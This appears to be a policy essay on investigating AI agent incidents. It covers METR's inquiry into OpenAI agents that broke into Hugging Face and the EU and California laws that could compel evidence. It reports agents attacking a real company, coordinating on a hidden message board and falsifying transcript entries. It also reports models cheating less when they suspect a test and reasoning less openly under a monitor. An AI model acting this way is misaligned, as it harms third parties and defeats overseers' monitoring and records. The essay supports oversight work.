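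One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 a chance to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but if the result holds, a replay that looks like a test could hide a serious fault.

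The problem is much smaller for the tenant's chat than for an agent. A model has no information about its situation beyond what it receives, so if the auditor supplies exactly the text that arrived on 9 March, the model has the same reason to suspect a test as it had then. The auditor can introduce clues by making a counterfactual edit that reads unnaturally, or by filling a gap with unrealistic data, such as a database in which every tenant has the same birthday. The auditor should therefore compare how often the model mentions a test in the changed and unchanged runs.

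If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention noticing anything, that is only weak evidence that it noticed nothing, because recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI found that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models it had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor, so an auditor shouldn't mention one in the prompt unless the original prompt did.

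XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in replays of the July incident, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since a model can wrongly decide that real people are simulated. An auditor learns much less from good behaviour in a replay, but could test it by making the surroundings more realistic and checking whether the good behaviour lasts.

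## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

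OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report includes a long account of which records they received and how the gaps limited their conclusions.

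### What METR asked for and what OpenAI granted

On 28 July, METR listed what outsiders would need to investigate such an incident properly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the list. On 29 July, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on much narrower terms.

| What METR wanted for such an inquiry | What the investigators got |
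|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents, but not of HPIM, the unreleased research model behind about 95% |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
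| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

METR had also suggested that a narrower first inquiry could give the public some basic facts sooner, so starting with a short visit was not unreasonable.

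The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking exercises had contributed. The answer to that question spreads the blame, but the question was fair because the exercises' creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the required way.

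The list omitted three of METR's own questions: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That could explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers on the message board, but the investigators could not pursue it.

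OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which Hugging Face's own account and the transcripts support. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator rights over a piece of OpenAI's internal software then. METR had no authority to check whether that was the first time. In a conference talk in August, OpenAI disclosed activity that the investigation did not cover: agents had used unapproved message boards in training since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

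The lack of access to HPIM probably limited the investigation most. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", so its own researchers couldn't use the model either. This is an understandable precaution with a model that has just taken part in a break-in, but it made replaying most of the agents impossible.

Anthropic's investigation of attacks by its Claude models on real organisations gives some idea of what a replay might have added, because Anthropic could still run the models. In one transcript, an internal research model stopped its attack immediately after realising that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from various points in that transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the runs. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first account. In July it had said that its models seemed to attack because they believed the targets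 were simulated, and in September it conceded that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what a model had written about its beliefs.

METR had transcripts from over a thousand agents, so it could count how many made a particular choice. It could not rerun an agent with one message on the board changed to see whether the agent would still have joined the attack. Its answers about the agents' reasoning therefore depend largely on what the agents wrote down.

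### From 285 transcripts to 1,196

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited the investigators back on 5–6 August, after they raised questions about how it had put the data together, and again on 15–16 August, after they pointed out in their second draft that the data was incomplete.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI explained on the second visit that it had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This was a sensible way to find agents that had taken part in the intrusion, but it could not reliably count those that had refused to.

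Suppose 1,000 agents use a message board and 300 of them attack a company. A search for the company's name might return the transcripts of all 300, plus those of 20 agents that only discussed the attack. An auditor with just those 320 transcripts would conclude that 94% of the agents had joined in, when the true figure is 30%.

For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for transcripts containing the message board's address, regardless of whether the agent had interacted with Hugging Face. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from HPIM and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. About 100 of the original 285 were not among them, so the investigators had roughly 1,300 in all. The wider set lets an auditor measure what share of the agents that could have joined the attack did so. METR found that of 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly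 joined.

The later visits also corrected a misreading of "PHASEONE", a term that appeared often in messages on the board. The investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that, while active, sent about a tenth of the work assignments on the board. A report published after the first two days could have missed one of the main organisers.

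The investigators did not have time to repeat every earlier experiment on the larger set, and they warn that some of those results may omit relevant events.

### Gaps and false entries in the records

To estimate how much they still lacked, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts they had for the action that produced each one. This is the sampling test for a log's completeness, with the message board as the outside list of events.

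The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But they had a record of only a bit over 90% of that activity, because most of the transcripts had small gaps. Some of the agents' working environments had reset and wiped recent entries, and some transcripts broke off early. With a sample of only 100, both figures could be off by several percentage points.

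The test also does not cover agents that communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of the unapproved messages that passed through the same software. METR considered the estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Both organizations found signs that agents had also shared files through outside services, though METR's searches suggest that these channels carried only a small part of the traffic.

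The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. When agents influence one another, an auditor needs to know whether an agent read a message before or after it acted. The investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

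The investigators couldn't answer some questions because they never had the necessary records. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, and METR doesn't know why. OpenAI's server records might have shown whether somebody stopped the agents or they reached a limit, but the investigators could only ask for more data and couldn't search for it themselves.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, the agents had falsified entries so that the transcript showed one command when another had run. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed several cases the investigators knew about. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests.

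More ambitious tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. METR argues against this possibility on the grounds that there is a wide gap between crude tests and a perfect cover-up, so agents attempting such a cover-up should have left some half-successful attempts behind, and it found none. This is not proof, and METR does not treat it as proof, but the argument is reasonable when there are over a thousand transcripts to search.

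The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it, so they could have edited or deleted messages. METR thinks this unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it. METR did not have the transcripts from after 13 July that might have shown whether they did.

### A participant as analyst

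Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 2 million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation.

OpenAI supplied the model free of charge. The model's filters against hacking content interfered with the analysis until OpenAI gave the investigators a version without them. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators used about $400,000 in credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. That total is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit. An auditor without free credits could not easily have done the same work.

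The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

A subtler problem was that the AI analysts could be too lenient towards the agents. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent description. The AI analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

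METR found no specific evidence that either analyst had misled it on purpose, but acknowledges that it might not have noticed. It expects that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It adds that nobody could have investigated an incident of this size in the time available without AI help.

A future team could reduce the risk by having an unrelated model repeat part of the analysis. Using an open model on OpenAI's own computers would avoid sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. People could also read a few randomly chosen transcripts in full, since spot checks of passages an AI selected can't reveal what it passed over.

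### OpenAI's right to redact

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information from their report. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would let readers know what kind of information was missing.

The investigators' private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM, which anyone looking for the cause would want.

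The report opens with a statement that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is a useful assurance against undisclosed redactions, but it covers only information that METR judged important to the conclusions it reached.

OpenAI's own technical report on the incident drew partly on the outside investigation. METR did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the investigation's scope. The investigation therefore does not confirm OpenAI's account, even where the two agree.

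Cotra (2026) later argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders may have to trust that the investigators aren't lying in investigations like this one, but should see enough evidence to form their own view on difficult scientific questions. Otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra concedes that the team did not publish its prompts or code, but thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can.

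That seems a little generous. A careful reader can judge whether a published excerpt supports METR's point, but has to trust that the excerpt is typical. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the selecting, from billions of tokens.

### The dispute over independence

Critics objected that OpenAI had set the dates, supplied the data and kept the right to redact the report, and would decide whether to invite the same people again. They also thought three people were far too few. Some concluded that nobody should call the investigation independent, and that companies should have to submit to an independent investigation after a serious incident.

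METR took no payment apart from the free credits. It describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming during an unusually busy period, and calls the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations. Its larger concern is that fewer companies will allow outside investigations of future incidents if those that cooperate get harsher reports than those that refuse.

METR admits that this concern affected judgement calls it made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for the admission, which is also the critics' best evidence. An investigator who worries about future access has a reason to soften its wording even if the company never asks it to.

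The extra visits show some goodwill on OpenAI's part. It could have let METR publish with 285 transcripts, but it supplied a much fuller set after METR criticised the first one, which strengthened the findings about what happened on the message board. But METR could not have compelled it to do so, whatever the law may have required OpenAI to report to the authorities, and OpenAI was not as forthcoming on the questions about training, safeguards or its own response.

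### Later incidents and the investigation of Anthropic

METR's report covered 18 days in the summer and could not show whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern. This was one of the excluded questions, and it soon looked more important. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two from late August to mid-October, including another group of OpenAI agents that had reached the open internet without the company's knowledge.

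Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on 21 July also led Anthropic to search its own records. That search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in the records it was preparing for METR, an outside organization. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

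Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement with METR to investigate all four incidents. The terms are much better than OpenAI's. METR gets eight weeks instead of six days, with an option to extend, and it can read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* adds that the plan included access to the models, so METR could run the kind of replay that was impossible with HPIM.

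METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. The first eight weeks would have ended in early November if work began when Anthropic announced the agreement, so the two sides may have extended it.

Anthropic has meanwhile given METR a broader role. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Сизов reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

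The redaction terms were looser for METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic's research. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

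## Laws that can compel a company to hand over the evidence

METR could investigate OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed to give it access. Some laws can compel a company to give access, but nearly all of them give that power to a public authority. A regulator can demand a file and fine a company that withholds it. A private auditor may have a legal right to see the same file but has to rely on a regulator or a court to enforce that right. The tenant, who has less power than either, can complain to an authority or sue.

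### High-risk systems in the EU: Article 74

If the tenant's city were in the EU, a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with EU law, would supervise the city's chatbot. Anyone may complain to this authority under Article 85 of the AI Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act doesn't require it to investigate each one.

Article 74 sets out what the authority can demand, and its text is easiest to read in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that includes the July changes. The company that built the chatbot must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, so far as the authority needs them for its work. For source code the authority has to make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

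- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and record-keeping.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks it could make with the company's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

The Act doesn't define source code, so it is unclear which rules apply to a system prompt. An authority can get documentation at the first request, but it can get source code only after trying everything else. Most authorities would probably treat a prompt as documentation, but a company could argue that it is source code because it controls the product just as code does. The program that assembles the prompt is source code under any interpretation.

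In the tenant's case, the authority could meet the second condition fairly easily, because documentation cannot show which rules a server held in memory on 9 March. The first condition is harder to meet, because the authority has to connect its request to one of the Act's requirements, and a single wrong answer may not be enough. It could argue that a system that keeps running superseded rules is not accurate.

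Article 21 requires the chatbot's builder to give the authority, on a reasoned request, the automatic logs under the builder's control. These don't include the vendor's filter records, which the builder doesn't control. If the authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models, for that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

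General EU product law also lets authorities inspect premises without warning, obtain products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. These powers would have been useful against Volkswagen.

A company that gives the authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of a provider's main duties, the limits are €15 million and 3%. For small companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower, so a chatbot builder with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €100,000 for a misleading answer.

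Little of this would help the tenant yet. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, most of the Act, including Article 74, has applied since 2 August 2026. The authority already has the power to check compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as logging, but those requirements don't take effect until December 2027.

Two other articles are more directly relevant to the tenant. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, obtain documents on high-risk systems. Since the July amendments, these bodies go through the market surveillance authority, which must request the documents from the company if it doesn't already have them. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the system broke the law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise technical tests. Article 86 gives people affected by a high-risk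 system's decision a right to an explanation from the organisation that used it. But the city could answer in good faith that the limit is $2,400 and that the chatbot applies it, without knowing that one server was still running February's text.

### The AI Office's powers over whole products

On 24 July 2026, the European Union published amendments that moved some products from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The tenant's chatbot would stay with the national authority because its builder bought the model from a vendor. If the city had bought the whole product from that vendor, the AI Office would be responsible.

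The AI Office can send a company a simple request for information, which the company may ignore, although any answer it gives must be correct. It can also adopt a formal decision requiring the information, which the company must obey unless the EU's Court of Justice overturns it. In addition, the AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and appoint outside experts and auditors to help.

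The AI Office's power to order a company to retain data and documents may matter most after an incident. An order in the first week would prevent routine deletion of the vendor's copy of a request, if somebody had told the Office in time.

The AI Office can fine a company that refuses up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company continues to refuse. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the daily penalty could reach about €2.7 million.

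### The models themselves: Articles 91 and 92

Articles 91 and 92 cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, regardless of who builds products on them. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires vendors to keep, including the Annex XII material, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. That wording is broad enough to include a safety filter's error rates and internal tickets, if the Commission can explain why it needs them.

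The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office examine the model directly, either to assess compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt an investigation into such risks. The Commission may request access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code", and does not have to meet the two conditions that Article 74 imposes on national authorities.

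The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure on which the model runs
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it
- "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider"

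The vendor must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also require the vendor to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the vendor can't tailor its answers to the tests.

On paper, this is far more access than METR had at OpenAI. But the list covers a model as it exists now. To find out what a model did on a particular day, the Commission would have to request the records under Article 91, and the vendor may no longer have them.

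The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, normally after an open call. This is the nearest the AI Act comes to giving a private auditor compulsory access to a vendor's model, but the experts use the Commission's power and can't start an evaluation themselves. When the Commission judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the organisations with the most experience inside AI companies, including METR, got that experience through agreements with those companies. They may therefore find it harder to qualify than a university group that has never worked inside one.

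A vendor that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission could not impose penalties until 2 August 2026, a year after the first duties began, according to Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

Even Article 92 might not have compelled OpenAI to give access to HPIM, the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had not released HPIM. The exclusion would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol once OpenAI offered it in the EU, but few of the agents ran on that model.

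### An auditor's own right: Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, gives private auditors access rights that the AI Act doesn't. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, whether or not there has been an incident. They must give the auditor access to "all relevant data and premises", answer its oral or written questions, and not hamper or unduly influence the audit.

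X is one of these platforms, and Grok is built into it. An auditor examining how X controls the risks of its algorithms would have a strong argument for seeing the prompt that Grok receives, instead of the hand-copied version on GitHub. The auditor could also ask for the filters and a sample of logs. But X might reply that a record isn't relevant to the duties under audit, and the auditor can't overrule it.

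If an auditor cannot examine something, it must explain this in its report. The Commission receives the full report, and the platform must publish it, though it may remove confidential information from the public version. The Commission can then fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a refusal, but the Commission decides whether to act, and the fine may come long after the evidence has gone.

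The platform also chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to go easy on it. Article 37 is meant to reduce this pressure but doesn't remove it. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the preceding 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't take a fee that depends on the result.

The Commission has stronger powers under the DSA than auditors do. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. An Article 37 auditor could not have given that order. The article also covers only the largest platforms, so it doesn't help an auditor of a city's chatbot.

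### SB 53 and the incident California may not have had to hear about

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, which PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* describes as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

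SB 53 doesn't give outside auditors a right to see a company's files, and it doesn't give the state a general power to search for them. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and changed the definition of some kinds of incident so that they count only if they cause actual harm.

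That last change matters for the attack on Hugging Face. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and the law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
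3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

The attack injured nobody, and no known damage came near $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the attack did not trigger the reporting duty, because the definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year met the threshold.

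"Unclear" seems the better description. Some agents falsified their records, and OpenAI's exercises were meant to test whether agents could hack a target, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. But the falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests, and OpenAI could reasonably have said that they did not show a higher catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first, and the state may never learn of an incident the company decides not to report.

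A report would have given an investigator little information anyway. The law requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The report is exempt from public-records requests, according to Sidley's *SB 53*. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. A developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act.

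### State laws on third-party audits

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws on outside AI audits that three states enacted in 2026. Only Illinois requires an audit, which must be done annually under SB 315. The law also includes rules on access to the audit results and on their retention and publication, but a rule about who may read the results does not by itself give an auditor the right to open particular logs. The auditor's access will depend largely on its contract with the developer and on how the state responds when an auditor reports that it couldn't see enough.

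Three state laws deal with AI auditing but don't make companies hand over evidence. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state could license auditors. California's SB 813 sets up working groups on audit standards. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Registration could keep out incompetent or compromised auditors, but depending on how the state defines an audit, it might also stop an unregistered charity from testing the benefits chatbot for the tenant.

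A 2021 New York City law requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias each year. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites evidence that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The audit mostly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. An auditor can do that without seeing a prompt, a filter or a log, so the result may reveal a disparity but not its cause.

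If the tenant's city is in the United States, a lawsuit is probably her strongest tool. In pre-trial discovery, a court can order the city to produce its records, and the deployer and the vendor to produce theirs even if she isn't suing them. The sub-postmasters got Fujitsu's error log in a similar way. But a court will usually ask whether the cost of a search is proportionate to the claim, and one tenant's rent support is worth much less than the newspapers' case against OpenAI.

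### Bills and proposals

The ASSURE Act (AB 1) is a bill and has not become law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. According to her office, it would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which would bring in more efficiently trained models.

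Two other provisions of AB 1 would matter more to an investigator. The state would assign evaluators to work inside every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research. The company would no longer choose its examiners, which would address METR's worry about future invitations. The Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders, including ones to disclose information about a critical safety incident. Such an order could in principle have given investigators OpenAI's server records for the morning of 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at once.

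California's other major bill introduced that day, SB 27, is mainly about slowing AI development by limiting how much computing power companies can devote to AI research. White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that it would also set new transparency requirements. Mowshowitz supports both bills but says AB 1 has technical problems to fix.

Congress could override parts of either. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that nobody has formally introduced. For three years, it would block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Auditors could still benefit if the federal law gave them a strong right of access, since it would apply in every state, but a weak right could leave them with less than California or Illinois would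 have given them.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading labs, and let the government block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Anthropic has already let in evaluators from METR, so a legal duty to do so would burden it less than a rival that has refused. This is a weak objection to having the evaluators, because a duty that binds every leading lab would also stop Anthropic from withdrawing its invitation.

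A narrower federal proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, rather than provide access. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the proposal in October. These disclosures would not help explain an individual incident.

### The air-crash investigators as a model

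People who want compulsory investigations of AI incidents often point to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents and some serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers. The NTSB establishes the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but it can't fine a company for an unsafe design or order a change. The law also bars litigants from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. A company therefore has a little less to fear from its conclusions.

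After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recorders, and its maintenance records until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes or releases them. NTSB investigators may enter the site, inspect records and facilities, test parts, and issue subpoenas that a court can enforce. Anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years.

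The manufacturer still plays a large role. Under its party system, the NTSB invites companies whose products or staff were involved to supply technical experts, because manufacturers know their products best. These experts help gather facts under the NTSB's direction. Lawyers and insurers can't take part, and NTSB staff write the analysis, although each party may submit its view of the cause. RAND, a research organisation, warned in *Safety in the Skies*, a study the NTSB commissioned, that companies facing lawsuits have a conflict of interest in this arrangement.

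So METR's dependence on OpenAI's staff wasn't unusual in itself. But the NTSB can punish a party without losing access to its records, whereas METR could only have complained. In June 2024, the NTSB found that Boeing had given reporters non-public details about the Alaska Airlines flight on which a door plug had blown out in January. It cut off Boeing's access to the information the investigation was producing but kept the right to subpoena Boeing's records.

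The NTSB has also investigated software. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's records showed that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, discarding her earlier path each time. The designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber later ran the recorded data through its revised software and reported that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB thus had the log, the rules and the result of a counterfactual replay, though Uber had run the replay itself.

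The comparison with plane crashes fails for other AI products. A crash is hard to conceal, but a chatbot's wrong refusal may look like any other refusal. The FAA requires aircraft to carry recorders and approves each aircraft's design, so investigators can compare the wreckage with the approved design. Most AI products have no required recorder or approved version. A server may also overwrite the relevant data within hours during normal operation, whereas wreckage stays at the crash site.

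The NTSB also ran into the last problem in its Alaska Airlines investigation. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time, so it recorded over the accident. Investigators also couldn't find any paperwork for the removal of the door plug at Boeing's factory, apparently because Boeing's workers never created any. Because a subpoena can't produce a record that doesn't exist, an AI equivalent of the NTSB would need rules on what to record and an automatic duty to preserve it, as well as investigators with the right to demand it.

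A body that investigates AI incidents would also need computers. The NTSB can store wreckage in a hangar and examine it with its own equipment, but replaying an event on a leading model requires the weights, the serving software and a large number of chips. At present, investigators would probably have to borrow all three from the company under investigation.

### The evidence each law can reach

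| | AI Act, Article 74 | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | DSA, Article 37 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | National authority | European Commission and experts it appoints | Auditor hired by a very large platform | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Rule bundle | Yes, if it counts as documentation | The vendor's rules, not the deployer's | Yes, if relevant to the platform's duties | No, only the published safety framework |
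| Compiled instruction set | Code only under the two conditions | The vendor's part, including source code | Yes, if relevant | No |
| Vendor's safety documents | From the vendor through the AI Office | Yes | The platform's own, and any it has from suppliers | Summaries of some risk assessments |
| Inference logs | The builder's, under Article 21, from December 2027 | If the Commission needs them to assess compliance | Yes, if relevant | No, only a short incident report |
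| Replay environment | No, though an equality body can request tests | Yes, for models that still run | Tests of the platform's algorithms | No |

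## Grounds for refusing access, and ways to grant it under protection

A company can usually object to a demand for evidence, even when the law supports the auditor's demand. The vendor in the tenant's case might answer that its filter is a trade secret, that its contracts forbid disclosure, that the logs contain other people's messages, that its lawyers wrote some of the documents, and that a leak would help attackers. Each of these can be a good reason to restrict who sees the evidence and where, but is much less often a good reason to withhold it from everyone.

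### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. If it leaks, a court can punish whoever leaked it but can't make it secret again. AI companies have particular reason to worry because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, people can use even ordinary query access to work out features of a model's design, extract some of its training data or train a rival model on its answers. An auditor with the weights could do far more, and might later work for a competitor.

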